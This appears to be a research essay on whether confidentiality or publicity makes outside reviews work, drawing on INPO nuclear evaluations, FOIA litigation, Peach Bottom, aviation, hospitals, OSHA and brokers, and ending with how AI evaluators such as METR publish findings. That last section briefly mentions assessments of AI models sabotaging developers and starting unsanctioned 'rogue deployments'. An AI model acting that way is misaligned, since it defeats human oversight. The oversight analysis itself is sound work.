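INPO then joined the case as a defendant. It and the NRC submitted affidavits from experienced officials, who all said that secrecy was essential to candor. Critical Mass offered no evidence of its own and argued from inference. It pointed out that utilities' public event reports often admitted human error and that the NRC accepted them as truthful. It also argued that a worker who had made a mistake would fear his employer more than the newspapers, and INPO did nothing to hide its sources from their employers. INPO replied with an affidavit stating that its reports never led to discipline.

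Jackson again ruled for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He wrote that neither more declarations "nor a parade of witnesses" could settle in advance whether candor would suffer. He relied on the NRC's and INPO's shared belief that it would. He predicted that INPO would fight any demand for its reports, and that the two would end up duplicating each other's work and distrusting each other. NRC staff referred GAO to this ruling, but it supports them less than they implied, because Jackson upheld the secrecy without finding that it produced candor.

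On April 30, 1991, another D.C. Circuit panel reversed the lower court in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Judge Harry Edwards rejected the prediction that disclosure would spoil the commission's relationship with the industry. He reasoned that if such a threat were enough, any firm could make its documents confidential by threatening not to cooperate.

On the remaining question, the quality of the reports, both sides accepted that INPO would prepare them just as diligently if the public could read them. This concession rules out much of the prediction about reviewers, though a diligent analyst could still choose gentler words.

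As for the workers, the judges agreed that the NRC could withhold the reports if limited circulation was necessary to maintain their quality, but they found no evidence that it was. No working-level employee had testified, and the judges dismissed the officials' affidavits as "self-interested speculations." They could not tell whether the workers knew who received the reports. The reports did not name their sources, although an INPO vice president had testified that an informed reader might sometimes work out who was involved.

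The judges sent the case back and listed the evidence that would help:

- the full extent of the reports' circulation;
- testimony from workers whom INPO had interviewed, on whether limited circulation mattered to their willingness to speak;
- any sign that workers knew about the limits and relied on them before talking.

INPO was well placed to supply this evidence, since its analysts routinely interviewed workers. But the NRC and INPO petitioned for a rehearing, and the appeals court vacated the panel's 1991 decision and reheard the case with all its active judges. In 1992 they affirmed Jackson's 1990 judgment by seven votes to four, on the same record that the panel had found inadequate. No court ever heard or tested testimony from the workers.

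### Protection by category

Buckley now wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), which held that commercial information a business voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the business would not customarily release it. The older test would still apply to information the government requires. Two of the three judges on the 1991 panel, Raymond Randolph and Stephen Williams, had followed the older test only because precedent bound them, and both joined the majority.

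Buckley called it "a matter of common sense" that people will stop cooperating with the government if it breaks their confidences. He reasoned that the government needs assurance that information is reliable when it compels it, but needs people to keep providing information when they volunteer it. The NRC had chosen to let INPO provide its reports voluntarily, so the court considered only whether INPO would keep providing them. It no longer considered whether plant workers would have told INPO less if its reports were public.

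Critical Mass objected that agencies and industries could now arrange to keep information secret. It alleged that the NRC had planned much wider mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The majority answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

Ginsburg, in a dissent that three judges joined, warned that under the new rule a firm could make a type of document confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. She also argued that the reports and the NRC's response to them would show how well the agency was protecting the public, which was the kind of knowledge Congress had wanted FOIA to provide.

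The Supreme Court declined to review the case. The Justice Department's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) then advised agencies that a submission counts as required only if they have actually used their power to require it. An agency that wants to protect a document can therefore choose not to use that power. The department still expected most commercial information held by agencies to remain under the stricter test. In its summary of the ruling, it acknowledged that INPO's reports might have failed that test.

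In 2019 the Supreme Court also dropped the stricter test's competitive-harm requirement, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in from food stamps. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning, as Randolph had wanted to do in 1991. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business. A 2016 amendment to FOIA requires agencies to show that they foresee harm from a release, which may partly revive the question of harm. But an organization in INPO's position can now usually keep its reports from the public without anyone proving that confidentiality makes people more candid.

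### Public Citizen's comparison

Public Citizen eventually obtained INPO documents without the courts' help. In December 1993 it published a comparison of 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. It found gaps in all eight areas INPO had reviewed.

The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that the NRC's public reports noted fewer than half of the shortcomings in the INPO documents, which dated from 1992 and 1993. INPO had cited 35 problems with the training and qualification of operators, and the NRC had addressed 13 of them. Public Citizen would not say how it had obtained the documents, and the newspaper could not verify them. INPO later confirmed that Public Citizen had released real evaluation reports, and complained that the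 group had obtained them surreptitiously.

Public Citizen concluded that the NRC had given up on tough regulation. The figures could also be evidence that confidentiality makes reviewers more candid, since those who wrote in private recorded more faults than those who wrote in public. But the two groups also differed in other ways. William Beecher, an NRC spokesman, said that INPO looks beyond the safety matters the NRC regulates and would naturally list more problems. James Riccio of Critical Mass replied that many of the problems did concern safety, because badly trained operators might mishandle an emergency.

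The counts are also hard to compare, because a single NRC criticism of a plant's training could correspond to several INPO findings. The NRC's inspectors may also have been mild for reasons unrelated to publicity. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* cites a 1993 report by the NRC's inspector general in which inspectors said they had been discouraged from finding violations and lost rewards or promotions if they did.

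Two senators asked the NRC to explain the differences. In its reply to Joseph Lieberman, the NRC agreed that the comparison raised concerns and said its staff had started checking each major INPO finding at the Millstone plant against its own inspection reports. The NRC (1994) sent the results of a completed review to Howard Metzenbaum that April. Such a check can show whether the NRC missed a fault or had recorded it elsewhere, but not what INPO's reviewers would have written for the public.

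Comparing INPO's reports with one another would be a better test of whether secrecy makes reviewers blunter. When INPO wrote the early 1980s evaluations that the NRC released under FOIA, the agency still kept copies, but it had stopped by 1992. If secrecy makes reviewers blunter, the reports from 1992 and 1993 should describe similar faults in harsher terms than the earlier ones. The comparison would be imperfect, since plants and INPO's standards changed over the decade and the earlier reviewers may never have expected a release, but it is possible because both sets of documents have been public for decades.

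PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, criticized Deloitte's culture bluntly, though they knew that the passage would become public if the firm failed to act. Reviewers who do not need a firm to invite them back can evidently be somewhat frank even when their criticism might be published, but this one passage does not show how many others the inspectors softened.

### Aviation and hospitals

Jackson compared INPO's reports to the proceedings of hospital committees where doctors review one another's cases. He also noted that if the NRC's own investigators had written the reports using INPO's methods, FOIA would probably have protected them from disclosure as internal government documents. He based this on a Supreme Court case about an Air Force investigation of an aircraft accident. Aviation and medicine both have longer experience with confidential reporting than the nuclear industry, and some of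 that experience has been quantified.

The largest increase in reporting occurred in Denmark. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) describes a 2001 law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for incidents they reported, except in cases of serious misconduct. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year.

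Most of that increase came from minor events that nobody had reported before. A fairer comparison is for incidents in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, where reports rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The actual number of these incidents over Denmark is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers were almost certainly disclosing more. But the law introduced confidentiality, immunity and a duty to report at the same time, and there was no comparison group. Controllers who had feared losing their jobs might have reported just as much under a law that gave them immunity but published the incidents.

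The reporting program for American pilots separates some of these protections. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database, and pilots keep reporting their mistakes anyway. Since NASA also removes the airlines' names, we can't tell from the program how pilots would behave if publication embarrassed their employers.

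The medical evidence is less favorable to confidentiality. Nearly every state gives hospitals' peer-review committees some legal protection, usually by keeping their records out of malpractice suits. Susan Scheutzow's *State Medical Peer Review* (1999) compared states with different protections, measuring peer-review activity by hospitals' reports of action against doctors to a national data bank. It found no sign that the protections increased activity. But committees could have franker discussions without disciplining anyone, and this measure would miss them. States may also have passed stronger laws because their hospitals were already reluctant to carry out peer review.

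Hospital incident reports allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare them with patients' records. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Reviewers had identified harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, and the inspector general asked the hospitals which of those events their internal systems had recorded. The systems had recorded about 14 percent of them. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report.

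The public could not read the reports in these systems, so keeping them inside the hospital was plainly not enough to ensure that staff reported incidents. The study does not show how much lower the figure would be with publication. Evans and colleagues asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia what kept them from reporting (*Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting*, 2006). About 58 percent of the doctors and 62 percent of the nurses cited the lack of feedback. People's accounts of their own motives are not fully reliable, and few would readily admit to fear. But if the answers are even roughly right, a hospital could get more reports by telling staff what it did about earlier ones.

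### Protecting the speaker or the firm

NASA's program keeps the pilot's identity confidential. INPO's event reports left out the names of the workers who had spoken, but their employers received the reports and could often have guessed who they were. INPO kept the plant's troubles secret from the public, which mainly protected the utility.

Keeping a plant out of the newspapers may matter little to a mechanic, because it does not protect him from a supervisor who reads the report. At a public meeting, the NRC acknowledged that employees of some plants were not always comfortable raising safety issues and that some had suffered discrimination. Reviewers help a mechanic more by interviewing him alone, leaving out details that would identify him, and making sure the utility cannot punish him.

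INPO argued in court that workers speak freely among nuclear professionals, who will understand them, but would hold back if their remarks might embarrass colleagues or the industry in public. This kind of loyalty is plausible, and anonymity would not overcome it. The 1991 panel wanted workers to testify about this very point.

INPO's officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive, which is an argument about managers. In their case, confidentiality that protects the firm could increase what reviewers hear, because the firm controls access to the people they interview.

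Naming a plant in a public report can also identify its workers. If only three people maintain a certain pump and the report describes that pump, anyone who knows the crew could identify them. Publishing the plant's rating without describing the incident would avoid this, as would waiting a few years to publish the report. Neither requires keeping the plant's name secret permanently.

### When the reviewer can compel access

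A firm's threat to stop sharing documents is much weaker once a reviewer has legal power to demand them. The NRC's 1987 concession weakened Pate's warning in this way. Compulsion also reduces management's control, because a utility that must admit reviewers cannot demand secrecy as a condition of letting them in.

Legal compulsion is much less effective with the mechanic. A subpoena can make him appear and answer questions, but the reviewer has to know what to ask, and his most valuable information may be a suspicion he has never written down. The courts' older test allowed for this by letting even required information stay secret if publicity would make it seriously less reliable. Buckley's majority kept that rule for required submissions.

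Candor matters more when a reviewer relies on what people say. An outside evaluator who tests an AI model directly can measure some dangerous capabilities without asking the staff anything, but may need them to say whether the company's own tests found something worse. An INPO team can watch a crew at work, but it needs the crew to tell it what happens on the night shift.

Denmark's law required air traffic controllers themselves to report incidents, and in exchange it gave them confidentiality and protection from punishment. They therefore had a reason to speak that did not depend on their employer's goodwill.

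## Whether publicity changes firms' conduct and keeps the overseer honest

An air traffic controller's report of a near miss helps only if someone then changes a procedure. Advocates of publicity say it makes such changes more likely by deterring neglect, and also keeps the reviewer honest. Economists have tested the deterrence claim with data, but most work on the reviewer's honesty is theoretical.

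The effect of publicity is hard to test because publicity usually comes with a punishment. If a firm improves after paying a fine and appearing in the newspaper, the fine alone may explain the improvement. A good test compares firms that received about the same punishment but different amounts of publicity.

### Press releases on workplace safety

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about serious violators. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, the threshold was a fine of at least $40,000, and the releases went to local media and trade publications. Johnson (2020) used that threshold as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. A factory fined $41,000 and one fined $39,000 have probably committed similar violations and pay almost the same amount, but only the first gets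 a press release. Which side of the threshold such a factory falls on is largely chance, so any difference in what happens afterwards is probably due to the press release.

Johnson, an economist at Duke University, found that after OSHA issued a press release about a firm's violations, nearby facilities in the same industry complied substantially better with the rules and had fewer injuries. He estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In a 2017 draft, Johnson calls the effect on other firms general deterrence and the effect on the publicized firm specific deterrence. Safety+Health reports that the offending employers improved too, but Johnson claims the gain only for other facilities in his published summary.

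This is the best evidence that publicity affects firms in a way punishment does not. The neighboring firms had paid nothing, and a fine just under the threshold was almost as large as one just over it. Johnson's result suggests that, at least in workplace safety, regulators who rely on penalties alone give up a cheap way to improve compliance. FERC and NERC staff prefer to rely on penalties alone for cybersecurity violations.

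OSHA would still need inspectors, because it has nothing to announce until one finds a violation. The figure of 210 is also an average, and the fifth press release in the same town would probably worry employers less than the first.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from workers, such as organizing or quitting. Publicity therefore works partly because its readers can hurt the firm. An American Economic Association summary of the study warns that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might blunt the effect, though Johnson thinks social media might take over some of the newspapers' role. Households that buy power from a monopoly utility have much less leverage than a factory's workforce, so the effect may not be as large there.

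Publicity also adds little when the people whose reaction matters to the firm are already informed, as audit firms' clients apparently were before the PCAOB released its criticisms.

### Brokers whose records anyone can read

FINRA's BrokerCheck puts brokers' disciplinary records online, but the rate of repeat offending suggests that public records are not enough to deter misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct. At some of the largest firms, the share was more than 15 percent. About a third of the advisers with misconduct were repeat offenders, and in a 2016 draft the researchers reported that prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

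About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those find another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hire them tend to pay less and to have worse records themselves, a pattern Egan and colleagues call "matching on misconduct."

Some firms seem to specialize in misconduct and sell to unsophisticated customers, while others use a clean record to attract customers who check. Misconduct is more common at firms with retail customers and in counties with many elderly people, low education and high incomes. According to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*, many small investors do not know that misconduct records exist.

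The study leaves open whether publicity deters misconduct, because every adviser in the data had a public record, and advisers whose misconduct stayed private might have behaved worse. It does show that publishing a record is not enough to keep repeat offenders away from customers. But past misconduct strongly predicts future misconduct, so the records can protect customers who look them up, even if publicity changes no adviser's behavior.

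Expungement provides the missing comparison because it removes a record that would otherwise stay public. In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) identified 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016, which suggests that brokers try to delete about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms report. Arbitrators approved 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers with earlier expungements were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, so many of the deleted records would have usefully warned customers.

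That ratio alone does not show that deletion causes misconduct, because brokers who ask for expungement have already attracted a complaint and may be riskier. Honigsberg and Jacob therefore used the random assignment of arbitrators. Some arbitrators grant requests more readily than others, so chance partly determines who gets a clean record. Among otherwise similar brokers, those who received expungement were more likely to reoffend than those denied it.

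An earlier version of *Deleting misconduct* reported that brokers' failed requests to delete misconduct records predicted future misconduct even more strongly than successful ones. Arbitrators have some ability to spot the worst brokers and turn them down, which makes the rejected group riskier on average. This is compatible with the finding that deletion makes new misconduct more likely for a borderline broker, whose result depends on which arbitrators hear the case.

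This has two plausible explanations. A broker with a clean page may feel less watched, and so lose the deterrent that advocates of publicity have in mind. Or the clean page may bring more customers and better jobs, and with them more opportunities to offend. Honigsberg and Jacob found that successful expungement improved brokers' long-term careers. Expungement also removes the record from the industry's registration database, so the study cannot separate how customers would have used the information from how employers would have.

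### Peach Bottom

Employers could read brokers' records and hired them anyway. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the people with the power to act also knew about the problems, but much of what they knew was confidential.

The fullest account is a letter dated January 11, 1988, from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a board committee at Philadelphia Electric, the utility that ran the plant. It was marked private and confidential, but the NRC later made it public, with attachments that include INPO's ratings, correspondence and field notes. Pate wanted to show that the utility had been warned, so his summary is not neutral, but most of the attachments were written as the events happened.

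INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. It told the utility's chief executive, Lee Everett, and his chief operating officer about "a pervasive unwillingness by managers and supervisors to confront" poor work. INPO came back earlier than usual, in December 1985, and put the plant in the lowest of the five categories it used at the time. Evaluators listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. They found that some operators read unauthorized material on duty. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit to Peach Bottom, and only three others had received the lowest rating.

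The utility's managers successfully challenged four or five items at the meeting on January 7, 1986, to discuss the results, and the discussion did not get past them. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett that the utility was using its knowledge to defend the status quo. Everett answered that Pate had misread the meeting and that the objections were meant to help INPO improve its inspections. He promised not to rest until Peach Bottom was among the highest-rated plants.

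In March 1986, operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO had warned utilities about this kind of mistake in December 1983 and later issued a fuller report, which the plant's operations engineer had removed from the operators' required reading. INPO's reviewer did not think a lack of training was a major cause, but Pate still raised the event privately with Everett. The next month, an INPO team watched a technical adviser sneak up behind the operator of a running reactor and kick him behind the knee. The supervisors who saw it did not reprimand the adviser.

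The NRC was reaching similar conclusions. In June 1986 it criticized management's "defensive attitude" in a report, and it also imposed a $200,000 penalty for errors by licensed operators. The NRC's chairman met privately with Everett that November. INPO evaluated the plant again in the fall and moved it up one category, though it attributed 20 of 39 recent events involving human error to poor guidance and supervision of operators.

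Late in 1986 the utility hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers told the utility's management what they were seeing, and when nothing changed they told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office learned on March 24, 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours; the other was already off for refueling. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months.

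Pate's chronology mentions no report of sleeping operators before the shutdown. INPO had correctly diagnosed weak supervision, but people who worked nights in the control room discovered its most alarming result.

#### After the shutdown

Everett then asked INPO for help, and INPO formed a panel of experienced nuclear managers to advise on the recovery. The utility's leaders still treated the trouble as a problem with the plant's operators. On August 28, 1987, Pate told the board committee that the company's basic approach to running its nuclear plants had not changed and was unlikely to change. At a public meeting on September 14, managers told the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) quotes an NRC spokesman calling Chairman Lando Zech's response "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give." According to Pate, the chief operating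 officer told a panel member that the reaction was about what he had expected.

INPO evaluated the plant that month and again gave it the lowest rating. In October, when INPO's team presented the results of a separate review of headquarters, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganized.

In December the panel and INPO heard that the operators' conduct had been worse than the utility had told them. INPO asked to see the records of the utility's internal investigation. The utility refused, then agreed after Pate insisted. An INPO manager found about seven inches of paper, mostly interviews. At least one witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games and rubber band fights, and one said a shift crew had laughed as it threw a quality inspector out of the control room.

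This counts against the argument that confidentiality produces candor. The utility had asked INPO for help and knew that INPO would keep what it learned confidential, but the utility's managers still told INPO less than they knew. The General Electric engineers, by contrast, were candid with a regulator that could punish the company.

In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He wrote that headquarters was responsible and that nobody there appeared to have been held accountable, although many people at the plant had lost their jobs. He recommended bringing in managers from outside. He also asked Everett to share the letter with the insurer NEIL, the plant's other owners and senior NRC officials, and supplied a copy for each board member.

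The utility sent the letter to the NRC on January 29, accepting full responsibility but maintaining that Pate had raised no new substantive issues. Three Mile Island Alert, an advocacy group, reports in its chronology that the utility's president resigned on February 3, after INPO's criticisms became public. By the time the utility reported to the NRC on its recovery, it had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, and a new head of nuclear operations, Corbin McNeill.

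Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, asked the NRC's commissioners to act against the company and the shift staff. That August, the NRC proposed a record fine for the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current and former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC approved the restart plan in October, held public meetings in nearby counties, and voted in April 1989 to let the plant reopen. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* estimated that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million.

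#### What finally moved the utility

INPO's confidential findings had little effect at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant. From late 1984 INPO met privately with the chief executive and sent ratings and letters. In November 1984 the utility also agreed, as a condition of insurance, to let its insurer, NEIL, see INPO's evaluations. INPO did help after the shutdown, by keeping attention on headquarters when the company wanted to blame the operators.

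But Peach Bottom is not clear evidence that publicity works either. The June 1986 fine was public, and it also failed to change how the operators behaved. The shutdown differed from the fine mainly in costing more than a thousand times as much. The leadership changed only after Pate's letter, but within about three weeks the letter had gone to the board, the regulator and the public, so nobody can say which audience mattered most.

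INPO's defenders can point out that this case is known because private pressure failed. According to slides from an industry presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can take its concerns to a company's board, its pressure can lead to a shutdown, and executives can lose their jobs. If INPO quietly persuaded a board to replace a bad manager in 1986, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of every plant INPO has rated in its lowest category and what happened next. INPO could publish that list without naming the plants.

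At Peach Bottom, though, Pate first briefed the board committee in August 1987, more than two and a half years after INPO's first warning and only because the committee asked. Ellis, a former head of INPO, has called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient." Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives a much more favorable account of INPO overall, but Philadelphia Electric's managers seem not to have taken the NRC power that backed INPO seriously until the NRC used it.

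### When a self-regulatory organization gains by keeping quiet

INPO kept criticizing Philadelphia Electric, one of its own paying members. The economist Javier Núñez Errázuriz has studied when a self-regulatory organization would prefer to stay silent.

In his models, customers cannot judge the quality of what they buy, such as legal or medical advice. They rely on the profession's own organization to watch its members, but they cannot see how closely it does so. They see only the frauds it exposes, and in *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción*, by Nuñez, Díaz and Vargas, they use those reports to infer how good the service is. An exposed fraud could mean either that the organization is vigilant or that many members cheat.

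Núñez Errázuriz (2007), in *Can self regulation work?*, first assumes that nobody takes bribes. In that case, the self-regulatory organization detects, exposes and deters fraud only if exposing it improves the organization's reputation. Whether it does depends on how customers interpret the news. If they conclude that the whole profession is dishonest, the organization does better to say nothing, so it has little reason to look for fraud.

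He then allows a member who has been caught to pay the organization to hide the fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposing the fraud would gain the organization $2 million in reputation but cost the member $5 million in outside punishment. Both are better off if the member pays the organization $3 million to keep quiet. The organization's interest in its reputation therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, because a member with more to lose can pay it more than exposure is worth.

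Even so, Núñez finds more monitoring and less fraud under a bribed organization than with no self-regulation. This is probably because the organization has to find fraud before it can sell its silence, and paying for silence makes fraud less profitable. Nuñez and colleagues conclude that fraud is probably higher when the organization can be bribed than when it is honest. So customers probably do best with an honest self-regulatory organization, less well with a corruptible one, and worst with none.

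In practice, a payment need not be cash. A large member could threaten to cut its funding or offer a reviewer a good job. None of this shows that INPO, FINRA or NERC has hidden misconduct for money, but the models show that an organization's concern for its reputation is not enough to rule it out.

Núñez Errázuriz (2000), in *A repeated game of self regulation*, models a self-regulatory organization that deals with its customers repeatedly, which should make reputation more valuable. He still finds five obstacles to the organization monitoring its members at all, and he finds that parallel public regulation can strengthen its incentive to do so. In a more general paper, *La autorregulación como concepto regulatorio*, he concludes that reputation often fails to make such organizations warn consumers about fraud or negligence, and that a public regulator can improve matters considerably. A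 public regulator helps partly because staying silent about a fraud is much riskier if someone else may find it.

#### Detecting a cover-up

Publishing cases by name is not enough to reveal a cover-up. If an organization publishes five cases in a year, outsiders cannot tell whether it found only five or found fifty and withheld the rest. A fall in the number of cases could mean better conduct or a more lenient reviewer.

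To tell the difference, somebody has to look for faults independently. A government inspector could re-examine a random sample of the firms that the organization has reviewed and compare the two sets of files. If the organization missed a serious fault, it may have been careless or unlucky. If it recorded the fault but closed the matter without a good reason, it may have covered the fault up. The inspector therefore needs the organization's private files, including those on the cases it dropped.

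The public could learn the result of this check without learning which firms had faults. The public would need to know how many reviews the organization did, how many faults it found, how it closed each type of case, and how often the government's inspectors disagreed with it. Honigsberg and Jacob's finding that arbitrators approve 84 percent of expungement requests similarly shows that a process is lenient without naming any broker. The SEC's inspections of FINRA give the public only part of this benefit, because much of what the inspectors find stays private.

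Keeping the overseer honest may therefore require publishing less about firms than deterring them does. The press releases Johnson studied worked by naming the employer that committed a violation, which totals would not have done.

### Multiplying faults found by faults fixed

Reviewers may find more faults when their findings are confidential, but firms may fix a larger share of those faults when the findings are public. Multiplying the share of faults found by the share of those that firms fix gives the share of all faults fixed under each policy. The numbers below are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any of the industries discussed here.

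| Invented figures for 100 faults | Secrecy | Publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 80 | 60 |
| Share of found faults that firms fix | 50% | 75% |
| Faults fixed | 40 | 45 |

In this example, firms fix slightly more faults under publicity than under secrecy, even though reviewers find a quarter fewer. Firms fix 40 faults under secrecy, so if they fix 75 percent of published faults, reviewers must find about 53 of the 100 for publicity to match that. If staff became so guarded that reviewers found only 50, firms would fix about 37 under publicity, and secrecy would be better.

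The result depends heavily on how well private pressure works. If firms fixed only 10 percent of faults under secrecy, as might happen with managers like those at Peach Bottom before the shutdown, they would fix 8. Publicity would then lead to more fixes even if reviewers found only 11 faults. If firms fixed 90 percent under secrecy, they would fix 72, which is more than the 60 faults reviewers would find under publicity.

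This calculation leaves out Johnson's main result, that publicity improves firms nobody has written about. Suppose publicity prevents 10 of the 100 faults from arising. Secrecy still leaves 60 unfixed, and publicity now matches that if reviewers find 44 percent of the remaining 90, so the break-even point falls from 53 percent to 44 percent. An industry where firms watch each other's press coverage can therefore lose more candor before publicity does worse than secrecy.

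The calculation also treats all faults as equally serious and ignores how long repairs take. If publicity mostly uncovers small faults while staff hide the dangerous ones, the totals will be misleading. The calculation assumes every finding is correct, but publishing a false accusation can ruin a firm that has nothing to fix.

The most important omission is harm from the published information itself. In the first example, publishing 60 findings fixes five more faults than keeping them secret. If more than one in 12 of those publications causes as much harm as an unfixed fault, publicity does worse than secrecy. OSHA can announce that a factory's saw has no guard without helping anyone cause an injury. But an attacker can use a published finding about a utility's firewall until the utility makes the repair, and may try the same method on other utilities that have not fixed theirs.

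## What outside reviewers of AI developers may publish today

FINRA and NERC publish or withhold findings under written rules that apply to every firm they oversee. External evaluators of AI models have no such rules. Each evaluator negotiates a contract with each developer that sets who may read the results. In the summer of 2026, one nonprofit did two reviews at OpenAI and could be open about redactions in only one of them.

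That nonprofit is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California. It is involved in most of the arrangements whose terms are public, and its *Featured Research* lists at least eleven projects with developers since August 2025. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and credits to run them.

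### OpenAI's terms for external testers

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's usual terms for outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and in exchange some get models without the usual safeguards or can read the text in which a model reasons before answering. OpenAI reviews and approves what testers want to publish, checking it for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all testers and says that payment never depends on the results.

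The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this description are stricter than the description. Under one excerpt, a tester may use its work in academic publications only if the text discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester who objected to an edit would therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish the disputed passage, and possibly to explain the clause that allowed the edit.

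Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers disclose most information after two years, except trade secrets, and publish results from a model version that OpenAI has released to the public. If a tester measures a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses in June and OpenAI releases the model in August, the tester can repeat the test on the released version and publish without approval, but still needs OpenAI's consent to publish the June result. If the June version had no safeguards, the August version may refuse the same questions, and the published result would then understate what the model can do once someone gets around its refusals.

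In practice, OpenAI has allowed a good deal of disclosure. It summarizes outside tests in its system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, and it has let METR and the evaluator Apollo Research publish their own reports. When it asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The Syracuse residents who worried about Nine Mile One wanted a similar sign from INPO of whether criticism had led to repairs.

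METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 gives an idea of what the company removes. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

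### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is very low, and METR publishes reviews of some of these reports. The reviewer's job resembles an auditor's, since the company makes a claim and an outsider gives an opinion on it.

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote an assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text, along with the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also called several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

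METR (2026) was more critical of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about whether AI could automate research and development, writing that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still accepted the conclusion, largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic's arrangement with METR did not stop METR from publishing these criticisms.

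Anthropic planned to revise both documents in response, so METR published two reviews of each, one of the original and one of the revision. It told readers to rely on the first review. INPO also lets a plant's managers correct its draft reports, but outsiders see neither the drafts nor the final reports. METR's practice keeps the company's first attempt on the public record even after the company corrects it.

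A company can also leave evidence out of its report without a redaction to mark the gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. It partly made up for this by trying to indicate where its opinion rested on evidence the public could not see.

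### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them very hard to stop.

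Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report one week before publication and could comment on it but not veto it. METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

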